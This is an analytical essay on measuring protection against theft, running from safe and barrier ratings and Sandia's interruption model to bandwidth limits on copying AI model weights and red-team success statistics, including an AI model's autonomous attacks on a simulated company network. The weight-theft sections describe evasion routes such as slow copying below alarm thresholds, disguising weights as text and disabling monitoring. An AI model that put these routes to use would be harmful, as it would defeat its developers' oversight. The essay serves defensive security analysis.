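Tests of this kind are routine for safes. A safe maker claims only that opening its product takes a certain number of minutes with certain tools, not that nobody can open it. For an attacker with a fixed budget b, the time an attack takes and the probability of compromise describe the same curve, and a safe's rating is a claim about one point on it. For example, if half of such attackers would succeed within 40 days, then P(b, 40 days) is 50%.

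### Minutes against named tools

Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), an American standard known as UL 687, sorts combination-locked safes into classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. TL means the safe resists tools, and the number is how many minutes it should resist them. Further letters add torches and explosives, and "X6" extends the protection from the door to all six sides. *How Safe Is Your Safe?*, in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, lists ten classes. A safe in the highest, TXTL-60X6, should resist tools, torches and explosives on every side for an hour.

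The minutes count only the time a tool is on the safe, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store. In a TL-15 test, two people attack with common hand tools and electric tools. They succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it, according to *Burglary Rating Classification*, a page by another dealer, Security Safe Store. TL-30 doubles the time and adds power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works.

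UL's *Testing Looks for Easy Way to Rob an ATM* (2019) describes a test under a related standard for cash machines. Two testers first studied the lock, hinges and door from the inside, because break-ins are sometimes inside jobs. They then broke several drill bits, swung an eight-pound sledgehammer many times, and opened the container in under 11 minutes. Knocking some screws out of place had dislodged the internal locking device. The manufacturer had to redesign the container.

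The definition of a successful attack matters as much as the time allowed for it. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* lists two levels of gun safe test, each lasting ten minutes. At the lower level, the testers try to make an opening of six square inches. At the higher level, they have the most advanced tools and succeed if they make an opening of two square inches.

Experts disagree about what the minutes mean outside the laboratory. JCK reports that a typical burglar could need three or four times as long as the testers and concludes that the rating is the minimum protection a buyer gets. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, disagrees because a burglar may have a tool or technique that nobody knew about when the safe was tested. He also thinks the rating is a poor upper bound, since burglars rarely work in laboratory conditions. The US government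 rates some of its containers at zero minutes against forced attack, yet opening one in the field may take an hour or longer. Blaze treats the ratings as guidelines, useful mainly for comparing safes.

Blaze seems right about this, and industry practice supports him. UL reviews listed security products every seven years, partly because burglars' tools improve. A 30-minute rating is therefore good evidence that a safe is stronger than one that failed at 15 minutes, but weaker evidence of how long a particular burglar would take.

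### Rating the tools and the time separately

BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), the British standard for doors, fences, shutters and similar products, rates each product with a letter for the attacker's tools and a number for the minutes it resists them. A product rated C5 resists the tools in category C for five minutes. The eight tool categories, from A to H, and six durations, from 1 to 20 minutes, make 48 possible ratings. The table shows five of the tool categories.

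| Category | Examples of tools added | Attackers | Tools per attacker | Rating before 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Knife, pliers, short lever | 1 | 2.5 kg | SR1 (1 minute) |
| C | Crowbar, small axe, gas torch | 1 | 10 kg | SR3 (5 minutes) |
| D | Sledgehammer, felling axe, cordless grinder | 1 | 20 kg | SR4 (10 minutes) |
| F | Pickaxe, 36-volt power tools | 2 | 25 kg | SR6 (10 minutes) |
| H | Oxyacetylene cutter, concrete chainsaw | 2 | 25 kg | SR8 (20 minutes) |

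Until 2019 the standard had eight ratings, SR1 to SR8, and a rating for heavier tools generally also meant a longer time. Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* explains that buyers can now choose the tools and the time separately. According to IFSEC Global, a security news site, this helps against robbers who bring a sledgehammer but may be willing to spend only a few minutes. A shop worried about such robbers used to have to buy ten minutes of resistance, but can now ask for D1, D3 or D5.

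RAND's attacker classes resemble the older system because people, budget and time all increase together from one class to the next. A state that wanted a model's weights within a week would have OC5's budget but roughly OC1's time, so no class describes it.

In BRE Global's test, the team may experiment first and then attacks the product with the methods it expects to need the least working time. One timer measures working time, running only while someone is using a tool to try to change the product. Another also counts rests, tool changes and inspections, so a ten-minute test can last up to half an hour. The product fails if any attack makes a hole large enough for a block roughly the size of a person's torso (400 by 225 millimetres).

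This kind of rating estimates the minimum time an attack takes, which is more useful to a defender than an average. It does not cover methods outside the test. BRE Global excludes explosives, chemicals and vehicle impact, and for fences it also excludes climbing over and tunnelling under. The rating also gives no probability. A team that failed to get through a door in five minutes might have succeeded in six or needed an hour.

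BRE Global expects buyers who need a longer delay to combine products. Two F5 barriers, one behind the other, should hold up the same attackers for ten minutes. Adding the delays is reasonable for steel doors, because cutting through the outer one doesn't weaken the inner one. But if one password opens both layers of a computer system, an attacker who finds it can get through both in hardly more time than it takes to get through one.

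### Delay after detection

Delaying an attacker for ten minutes is useless if no guards come. In the 1970s, researchers at Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a method that combines delay with the chance that guards arrive in time. The method, named Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption in *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator.

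An analyst chooses a target and a path that a thief or saboteur might take to it, and divides the path into tasks, such as cutting a fence or forcing a door. Each task needs an average duration and a standard deviation, which measures how much the duration varies. The analyst also estimates the chance that each sensor detects the intruder, the chance that the alarm reaches the guards, and the average and standard deviation of the guards' response time. The result is the probability of interruption, the chance that the guards arrive before the intruder finishes:

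P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(guards arrive in time)

Suppose that an intruder sets off a sensor and still has 300 seconds of work to do on average, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The guards need 240 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 48. If both times follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent, the guards' margin is also normally distributed. Its average is 300 − 240 = 60 seconds and its standard deviation is

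√(60² + 48²) ≈ 77 seconds

The margin has about a 78% chance of being positive. If the sensor detects 90% of intruders and 95% of alarms get through, the probability of interruption is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.78, or about 67%. The intruder therefore has about a one-in-three chance of finishing, even though the average margin is a minute.

Guards who arrive in time can still lose, so analysts multiply the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralisation, the chance that the guards stop the intruders once they meet. If the probability of neutralisation is 80%, the system's overall effectiveness is about 54%. EASI assumes an adequate response force, so planners have to determine how large the force must be by other means, such as mock battles known as force-on-force exercises.

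The time an attack takes protects a site only if it comes after the attacker has been detected. In *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, Bennett and Sasser (1978) describe a saboteur who climbs a fence, crosses a yard and forces two locked doors. This takes 10.6 minutes on average and the guards need only four, but the probability of interruption is just 35%. The table, based on their figures, shows why.

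| Sensor | Chance of detection | Average time left | Chance that guards arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera halfway across the yard | 30% | 7.6 minutes | Nearly 100% |
| Alarm behind the outer door | 97% | 3.6 minutes | 13% |
| Alarm behind the inner door | 97% | 6 seconds | Practically zero |

The two best sensors go off too late for the guards to interrupt the attack, so improving the inner door's alarm from 97% to 100% would not change the probability of interruption. That probability would rise to 75% if the camera detected 80% of intruders instead of 30%, or to 91% if the guards needed two minutes instead of four. By the same formula, a sensor that goes off when someone starts to force the outer door would also raise it to 91%, because the three minutes spent on the door would then come after the alarm.

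In Sandia's later training material, *Path Analysis* (2011), students find the "critical detection point" on a path, which is the last point at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. In the example, this point comes before the outer door gives way.

Intruders can choose their path, so a good result for one path proves little. Sandia's program SAVI examined every possible path through a facility to find the ten most vulnerable. *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (Snell and Bingham, 1989) describes SAVI's successor, which calculates both the chance of interruption and the chance that the defenders win.

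EASI's results depend heavily on its inputs, and Bennett and Sasser leave the user to make sure that these are realistic. *Adversary path analysis of a physical protection design using a stochastic approach* points out that the model gives no uncertainty for its result, and adds a simulation that does. In the 300-second example, if the analyst knew only that the sensor detects between 50% and 95% of intruders, the probability of interruption could be anywhere from 37% to 71%. A nuclear site can narrow that range by having staff climb the fence a few hundred times and timing the guards. This kind of testing is harder for the owner of a computer network, because intruders don't all get in by the same route.

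### Effort in place of time

Some security tests in computing also have a fixed length. PSA Certified (2022), a scheme for security components in the chips of connected devices, describes its Level 2 as a fixed-time evaluation by a test laboratory. But a laboratory that finds no flaw in the allotted weeks can't estimate how much longer it would take to find one, so it has learned less than a laboratory that fails to drill through a steel plate.

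In 1993, Bev Littlewood and colleagues asked whether they could measure security with the mathematics of reliability, which predicts how long a machine will run before it fails. They proposed replacing time with effort, which includes an attacker's time, money, skill and equipment. Time alone is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, since it may go a year without being attacked or face a thousand attackers in a day. An attacker who bribes an administrator may also spend a lot of money and hardly any time. On this view, the natural measures of security are the average effort to the next breach and the probability of withstanding a given amount of effort.

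The proposal was theoretical and left open how to combine a month of work and a $50,000 bribe into one number. P(b, t) avoids part of this problem by keeping the budget b and the time t separate.

Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson tested the idea at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They had students attack a university computer system, using ordinary user accounts, and recorded how much time the students spent working. In their 1997 paper, they proposed that an attack has three phases. Beginners first learn how to attack and seldom succeed. They then work through known methods and succeed often. When those run out, they have to invent new ones, and successes become rare again.

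In the middle phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, which is also common in reliability work. If the average time between breaches is T, the chance of a breach within time t is

1 − e^(−t/T)

If the time to a breach is exponentially distributed with an average of four working hours, an attacker would have an 86% chance of at least one breach in eight hours. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so someone who has worked for eight hours without success is no closer to a breach than someone who has just started.

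The experiment is evidence that attack times can follow a regular pattern, but the attackers were students who used known methods on a system they could already log into. A developer that has repaired every known flaw mostly has to worry about the third phase, for which the experiment provides little data.

Miles McQueen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory tried to calculate the time without running an experiment. Their model, from the mid-2000s, estimates how long an attacker of a given skill needs to compromise one component of a network. It distinguishes an attacker who already has a working exploit for one of the component's known flaws, one who has to write an exploit for a known flaw, and one who has to find or wait for a new flaw. If the component has v known flaws, and the attacker has exploits for m of the k flaws known in all software, the chance of having at least one that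 works is

1 − e^(−vm/k)

The researchers assumed that an attack with a ready exploit takes one day on average. They used 5.8 days for writing an exploit, based on how soon exploits had appeared after flaws became public.

Suppose that an attacker has exploits for 5% of all known flaws. Against a component with ten flaws, the chance of having a working exploit is 39%. If the attacker always needs 5.8 days without one, the average attack takes 3.9 days. Repairing five of the ten flaws lowers the chance to 22% but raises the average time only to 4.7 days, an increase of about 20 hours.

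McQueen and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied the full model to an industrial control system. Security improvements had removed 86% of the system's known flaws, but the easiest attack went through a component that had lost only 42% of its own. The time to compromise that component rose by 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill. The case study is an illustration of the model, and McQueen and colleagues did not compare its results with real attacks. The 5.8-day figure also reflects the software and attackers of that period.

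In 2008, David Leversage and Eric Byres extended this approach from single components to whole networks. They divided an attack into states, estimated how long an attacker would spend in each, and added up the times along the possible paths to get a range of average times for a given level of skill. They demonstrated the method on an industrial control network and intended it for comparing systems, much as buyers compare safes. A comparison needs less accuracy than a prediction, because an error that affects both networks equally doesn't change their order. But the errors may not be equal if one network has twice as many undiscovered flaws.

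Hannes Holm's 2014 study, which had by far the most data, analysed every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The exponential distribution was a poor choice. A log-normal distribution, which has many short times and a few very long ones, fitted the times between intrusions significantly better. A Pareto distribution, which also has a long tail, was best for the time to the first intrusion. Computers that had already suffered intrusions tended to suffer the next one sooner.

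The shape matters because the average of such a distribution can be misleading. If the time to compromise follows a log-normal distribution with an average of 31 days and a median of ten, half the computers are compromised within ten days, compared with only 28% under an exponential distribution with the same average. A security team that planned for the 31-day average would be too late for most of its computers.

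Holm's times can't simply replace the students' working hours, however, because they measure calendar time, including periods when nobody was attacking. A computer may have lasted 200 days because it was well protected or because no attacker took an interest in it. The times also leave out undetected intrusions, which may include the most skilful ones. So the field data are good evidence against assuming an exponential distribution, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many weeks a determined attacker would need.

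### Limiting how fast weights can leave

A cap on the rate of outgoing data, like the one in the *SL5 Standard*, sets a minimum time for copying the weights. At one megabyte per second, for example, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to copy.

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it reported that it had introduced preliminary limits on the bandwidth of data leaving the environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, such limits make them slower to steal. Its systems could also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. The company expected eventually to make the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. It gave no figure for the limits. It also said that the work had forced it to understand how data flowed out of its systems, which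 helped with detection in general.

Like the steel door, the limit slows the theft, which helps only if defenders detect it in time to stop it. Suppose that monitoring has a 10% chance of detecting the theft on each day of copying, and that staff need two days to investigate and cut the connection. To keep the thief from copying the whole file, they must detect the theft at least two days before the copying would finish. The table shows the chance that they detect it by then.

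| Copying speed and file size | Time to copy | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s, 2 TB | 23 days | 89% |
| 1 MB/s, compressed to 0.5 TB | 5.8 days | 33% |
| 10 MB/s, 2 TB | 2.3 days | 3% |

A tenfold increase in speed almost eliminates the protection, because the developer needs nearly all the time that remains to respond. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to shrink a model that somewhat reduces its quality, would help the thief nearly as much. The developer could respond faster by having an automated system cut the connection as soon as it detects anything suspicious, which would raise the chance of interruption in the last row to about 22%. Without monitoring, the chance would be zero in every row, and the slowest limit would only delay the loss by three weeks.

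Interrupting the thief doesn't undo the copying, either. Guards who catch a thief at the gate can recover stolen nuclear material, but a thief cut off after 20 days keeps about 86% of the file. The value of that partial copy depends on which parts are missing and whether the thief can train replacements for them.

A developer that serves customers can't set the limit very low, because the model's answers have to leave too. At about four bytes per token, a service that generated a trillion tokens a day would send out four terabytes, twice the size of the weight file. A total limit of one megabyte per second would allow only about 22 billion tokens a day. The developer could send the answers through a separate channel and check that they look like answers, but a thief might then try to disguise pieces of the weights as text. A low limit is much easier to enforce in an isolated research network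 like the one in the *SL5 Standard*.

### Where the comparison with safes breaks down

A burglar who grinds into a safe makes noise and leaves a hole for the owner to find, but someone who copies a file leaves the original in place. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may look like an employee, and one who takes over the monitoring system can switch off every alarm at once. In EASI's terms, the chance of detection could then be close to zero at every point on the path, and no amount of delay would help. Blaze notes that buyers of safes for secret documents also care whether a break-in would be noticed, which is why some ratings distinguish attacks that leave obvious damage from attacks that leave none.

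Attackers can also do much of the work away from the target. UL's testers may study a safe's blueprints in advance, but they have to do the cutting at the safe during the timed test. A hacker can buy the same software that the target uses, spend six months finding a flaw in it, and then use the finished exploit in seconds. Those six months add to the attacker's effort but don't give the defender time to respond. The models of McQueen and of Leversage and Byres include the time spent writing exploits in the time to compromise, so their totals can't be used as the delay in EASI.

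An attacker can spread even the work done at the target over several sessions. Blaze describes how someone can work out a safe's combination over several interrupted visits, using small irregularities that can be felt or seen through the dial. Network intruders can also work in stages if they keep their access, and a thief may copy a little of the file each night to stay below the rate that triggers an alarm. A rate limit doesn't stop this, but a monthly cap on the total data that may leave without someone's approval would make it harder.

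The most troublesome difference is that a single flaw can remove the delay. Suppose that 5% of attackers know a way around the one-megabyte limit and can copy the weights in half an hour, while the rest need 23 days. The average is still about 22 days, but one attacker in twenty finishes before anyone has read the alert. As with the attacker's cost, a distribution would show this case, unlike an average, but only if the developer knew about the flaw.

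Safes have this weakness too. The cash machine in UL's test failed because of some screws, and Blaze found that many formidable safes have locks that a skilled person can open without force. But the maker can redesign the screws once, and the steel stays as thick as before. Software changes every week, and each change can introduce a new way around a limit that worked the day before. That is an argument for enforcing the limit in simple hardware that does nothing else, as the *SL5 Standard* proposes. It is also an argument for keeping the weights off any medium a person could carry, since someone can pocket a two-terabyte drive and walk out in a few minutes, whatever the speed of the network.

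## Protection stated as the success rate of test attacks

A developer can hire a red team to test whether someone could walk out with such a drive. If enough teams try, the share that succeed is an estimate of P(b, t) for attackers with the same budget and time. The developer doesn't need to guess what exploits cost or how long each barrier will hold. However, the method needs many attacks, and most organisations can afford only a few.

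### Counting successes

If each of n independent attacks succeeds with probability p, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k successes is

(number of ways to choose k attacks out of n) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The natural estimate of p is k ÷ n. Three successes in ten attacks and 300 in 1,000 both give 30%, but 1,000 attacks are much better evidence, and a confidence interval shows the difference. The usual "exact" method excludes a value of p if it would produce a count at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a count at least as low less than 2.5% of the time. The remaining values form the 95% interval, which runs from about 7% to 65% for three in ten and from about 27% to 33% for 300 in 1,000. If testers always used this method and its assumptions held, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

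When no attack succeeds, the natural estimate is 0%, which is hardly believable for a real system. The chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the tester looks for the value of p that makes this 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 10 test attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 26% at 95% confidence, and if 30 all fail, it is about 10%. For a larger number of attacks n, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n. The table shows how many attacks must all fail before a developer can claim a given rate with 95% confidence, and what those attacks would cost at RAND's budget ceilings for OC3 and OC4.

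| Claim about the success rate | Attacks needed, all failures | Cost at $1 million each | Cost at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 14 | $14 million | $140 million |
| Below 10% | 29 | $29 million | $290 million |
| Below 5% | 59 | $59 million | $590 million |
| Below 1% | 299 | $299 million | $3 billion |

One success among the 299 test attacks would raise the bound to 1.6%, and the developer would have to run many more attacks to bring it back under 1%.

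Showing that a defence is weak takes far fewer tests than showing that it is strong, which a handful of tests can't do. If five out of five attacks succeed, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 55%.

### What the calculation assumes

These figures assume that the attacks are independent, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the test attackers resemble the real ones. A developer that hires one team for one engagement can't rely on any of these assumptions.

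Ten attempts by one team aren't independent, because a team that doesn't know a certain technique will fail to use it all ten times. Suppose that half of all competent teams know a trick that always works and the other half have no way in. The true success rate is 50%, but a developer that hires one team has an even chance of seeing no successes, however often the team tries. If it hired ten different teams, the chance of seeing none would be 0.1%. Statisticians have a rough correction for such clusters:

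effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between attempts. With r = 0.2, thirty attempts are worth only about 4.4 independent ones, and the upper bound after thirty failures is roughly 49% instead of 10%. If one team fails completely and its attempts are perfectly correlated, the developer has in effect run a single trial, which leaves a bound of 95%.

The system also changes as staff install updates, open new connections and, if the test went badly, repair what the team exploited. After a repair the old count no longer applies, and strictly the developer should start again from zero. The developer may then be tempted to keep testing until no attack in a series succeeds, and to publish only that series. If the true success rate is 20%, a series of 14 attacks has a 4.4% chance of being clean in this way, but a developer that runs five such series has a 20%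 chance of getting at least one clean series.

Test attacks differ from real ones because a hired team works within the law and its client's rules. It can't blackmail an engineer or plant a colleague among the job applicants years in advance. It may also have advantages that an outsider lacks, such as network diagrams or permission to start from an employee's laptop. The success rate in tests can therefore be higher or lower than the real one, and the count alone doesn't show which.

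### Airport checkpoints

The best-known result of this kind comes from American airports, where *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015) reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an investigator set off the metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Government officials confirmed the results to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*.

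The failure rate was 96%, with an interval from about 88% to 99%. No plausible error in the count would make that a good result, but people disagreed about how skilled the testers were. Fishel and colleagues called them "Red Teams" and recalled that in 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, had described such testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screening procedures were. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, told a Senate committee about what were apparently the same tests in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015). He said that the testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training" and that they had visited eight airports, whereas ABC had reported dozens. If Roth is right, the tests did not exaggerate the threat, since a trained terrorist should do at least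 as well as an auditor.

Roth also said the results were consistent across every airport, which makes the interval more credible. If one or two bad airports had produced most of the failures, seventy tests at eight sites would be much weaker evidence.

Officials also disagreed about what the rate measured. Homeland Security officials told ABC that airports were still secure because they had other layers of security, such as sniffer dogs. Roth rejected this kind of defence in his Senate testimony that September, saying it would be misleading to suggest that the tests did not reflect the effectiveness of aviation security as a whole. He had found failures of technology, procedure and human judgement, and some layers were missing.

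In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, Schneier (2015) called the result bad, although he had long argued that screening doesn't have to catch every gun and bomb. Being caught ends the plot, so a checkpoint that catches half of all attackers may deter most of them, but a 4% catch rate gives them little to fear.

Within a day of hearing the preliminary results, the Secretary of Homeland Security called in the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to correct the deficiencies. He also moved the agency's acting head to another post. Investigators tested the checkpoints again in 2017. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark", while FOX 11's *TSA agents routinely fail security tests, federal probe finds* cites a CBS report of more than 70%. The news reports don't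 give the number of tests, so it's unclear whether this was an improvement on 96%. If there were 20 tests and 16 failures, the interval would run from 56% to 94% and overlap with the one for 2015. The new tests may also have differed in difficulty.

The TSA had also run its own covert tests for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed 26 of them and found that several factors could be compromising the results of tests run by airport staff. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, the TSA then reviewed its programme and concluded that its results were not reliable for national-level analysis. To estimate a trend, it had to design a new programme, "Index Testing", which it introduced in 2020 and which uses common procedures at a selection of airports to track how often screeners detect certain items.

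### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs a more elaborate test, the force-on-force exercise, at each nuclear power plant every three years. A mock attacking force assaults the plant while the guards try to stop the attackers. The exercise covers both the probability of interruption and the fight that follows. The attackers match a "design-basis threat", a description of the enemy that every plant must be able to defeat. The design-basis threat has the same function as an attacker class in RAND's scheme.

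The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the design of the test attacks used in 2025. Inspectors first walk the site, study the guards' positions and play through attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios that target suspected weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. The mock force tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, and simulates destroying it. Electronic equipment replaces weapons and explosives. The plant keeps its normal guards on duty and fields a second force for the exercise, so the defenders, unlike the airport screeners, presumably know that an attack is coming.

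The NRC calls an exercise effective if the plant carries out its protective strategy as approved, and ineffective if it fails to. In a marginal exercise, the guards stop the attackers in time to save some of the essential equipment, but not all of it. In an indeterminate one, something unusual distorts the outcome. The table combines the 2025 figures with those from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 and the NRC summary for 2023.

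| Year | Exercises | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 38 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 33 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Excluding the five indeterminate exercises, three of 101 were ineffective, or 3%, with an interval from 0.6% to 8.4%. How those five are counted matters almost as much as the sampling error. If all five were failures, the rate would be eight in 106, or 7.5%. But in one of the NRC's examples of an indeterminate exercise, the guards stop the attackers by methods outside the approved plan. Someone interested only in whether the attack worked would count that as a success for the defence.

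These rates also describe the industry as a whole, not any single plant. A plant normally gets two exercises every three years. If both go well, the upper bound on its own failure rate is 78%, and correcting for the same guards and inspectors taking part in both would raise it. To apply the industry's 3% to one plant, an analyst has to assume that plants are much alike. That assumption is more reasonable for nuclear plants, which share a regulator and a design-basis threat, than it would be for a few AI developers with very different networks.

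The NRC describes the number of ineffective exercises as stable, at zero to two a year since 2018. It rated the findings from all eight of them "Green", its lowest category of significance, which requires no further regulatory action once the plant has corrected the problem. In 2024 the agency said it would cut its own exercises from two per inspection to one, to reduce the inspection effort. After the 2026–2028 cycle, it plans only to observe one exercise that the plant conducts itself. One successful defence leaves an upper bound of 95% on the attack success rate, and a plant that organises its own test has an interest in passing it.

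In 2015, Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compared one failure in 23 nuclear exercises with a 95% failure rate at airports, and added a caveat about testing methods. Nuclear guards expect an armed assault, while airport screeners don't know which passenger has a fake bomb. These tasks are too different for the two rates to show which organisation is better at its job.

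### Red teams on military networks

Testers at the US Department of Defense attack networks, so their work is closer to the problem of stolen weights. The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sends red teams to attack military systems, often during large exercises. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* lists 45 assessments of operational networks, systems and missions in fiscal year 2021.

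DOT&E mostly reports its public findings in words, not numbers. In fiscal 2022, it wrote that advanced attackers and the department's own red teams "readily evaded" defences at the edge of a network. It took this as support for the "zero trust" approach, in which defenders assume that an attacker is already inside and strictly control access to data. A developer can learn from this finding which kind of defence not to rely on, but can't use "readily" in a calculation.

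When the office does give a count, it matters what was counted. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one DOT&E report found that in each of 16 exercises, at least one of the missions assessed was at high risk from even the least experienced attackers. This could happen even if most missions were not vulnerable. Suppose that each exercise covered ten missions and that each mission had a 30% chance of being vulnerable, independently of the others. Then there would be a 63% chance that all 16 exercises included at least one vulnerable mission. The finding is alarming for a commander who needs all ten missions to work, but it is weak evidence about the odds for any one of them. The office responded with more frequent assessments of live networks.

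DOT&E is unusually frank about how its red teams compare with real attackers. ExecutiveGov reports that the office conducted more than 50 assessments in fiscal 2018 and found a gap between the abilities of its red teams and those of advanced attackers. According to MeriTalk, the red teams were having more trouble getting into some systems, but the office judged that defences were not improving faster than foreign adversaries. The red teams' success rate could therefore have fallen while the risk from a foreign state rose. Four years later, DOT&E still said that shortages of money and staff limited its ability to portray state attackers.

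In fiscal 2025, DOT&E declined to judge how well the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of systems for US Cyber Command, would withstand cyberattack, because "insufficient data have been collected". DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends planning tests as statistical experiments and combining data from independent test events, to learn more from the tests the office can afford. Combining data could also help AI developers, since one company will seldom have enough tests of its own. However, the pooled data would describe an average developer, as the NRC's figures describe an average plant.

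### An AI attacker on a simulated network

Software can repeat an attack far more cheaply than people can, and it can start each time from an identical copy of the target. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes such a test. The institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. It estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model.

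A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The rate doubled, but ten attempts are few:

| Version of Claude Mythos Preview | Completed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tested | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Later | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. Overlap doesn't prove that the versions are equally good, so it is better to compare them directly. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the version made no difference and chance divided the nine successes between the two groups, a gap of at least three would appear 37% of the time. These counts are therefore not enough to say confidently that the later version was better. However, the institute had other evidence. In 3 of 10 attempts, the later version also completed a second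 simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

The completion rate also depends on how much computation the attacker may use. The institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still making progress near that limit, so an attacker with more computation would probably finish more often. *Beyond Success Rate* argues that the success rate in such evaluations is incomplete unless the tester measures it at a cost limit. In the notation used for security levels, 30% is an estimate of P(b, t) at one value of b.

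It is an estimate for one particular target, though, and that target had no defenders. The model began with access to the network, nobody was watching for intruders, and it paid no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Even modest monitoring could make a large difference over 32 steps. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and ejecting the intruder at each step, and the intruder did nothing to avoid them, a completion rate of 30% would fall to

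0.30 × 0.95³² ≈ 6%

These tests hold the network fixed and vary the attacker, so they measure the attacker's skill. To measure a laboratory's protection, a tester would have to hold the attacker fixed and send it against the laboratory's real network, or a faithful copy, with the security staff at work. The institute plans to add active defences to its simulations. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) agree that relevant tests probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A laboratory would want to use its own staff, since it needs to know how well they perform, but they would learn from each attempt, so later trials would no longer test the same system.

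### Tests of a developer's own weights

The same kind of count for a real AI developer is hard to find. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that penetration testing and red-teaming are important for securing advanced AI. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but his testimony gives no results from such tests. Neither RAND's 2024 study nor the *SL5 Standard* gives a success rate for test attacks on a developer's weights. Developers may have such figures and keep them private, since a published failure could help a thief. But a company could publish the number of attacks, the budget and time for each, and the number that succeeded, without describing how any attack worked.

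A developer could also get more trials for its money by starting the test inside its network. For an outsider who must first break in,

P(theft) = P(getting in) × P(theft after getting in)

P(getting in) can't exceed 1, so an upper bound on the probability of success once inside is also an upper bound on the probability that the whole attack succeeds. If a full operation costs $1 million and an attack from an ordinary employee's laptop costs $100,000, thirty failed attacks from the laptop would cost $3 million instead of $30 million and still support a bound of about 10%. The test would also cover a disgruntled employee with the same access. It wouldn't cover a thief who bribes an administrator or tampers with a supplier's update, because those attacks don't have to start from that laptop. The attackers who manage to break in may also be more skilled than the average test team, in which case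 the bound would be too low for them.

### Paths instead of rates

Many testers would say that they test to find and fix weaknesses, not to estimate a success rate. The NRC states that its exercises are meant to identify significant deficiencies in a plant's defences, and it has the plant put temporary measures in place while working on a lasting correction. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E reported that its teams had passed every vulnerability they found to the people responsible for the system. It also noted that some parts of military networks were well defended after several cycles of assessment and improvement. On this view, a developer gains more from learning that an intruder can reach its weights through a forgotten backup server than from learning that the success rate of test attacks is somewhere between 7% and 65%.

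One successful test attack proves that an attack path exists, whatever the sample size, and the developer can close it the next day. A programme designed to find paths can't easily produce a fair success rate, because testers who target suspected weaknesses will succeed more often than attackers who choose at random, and every repair changes the system under test. A developer with money for only three tests a year should probably spend it on finding paths, since three tests can't support a useful bound on the success rate.

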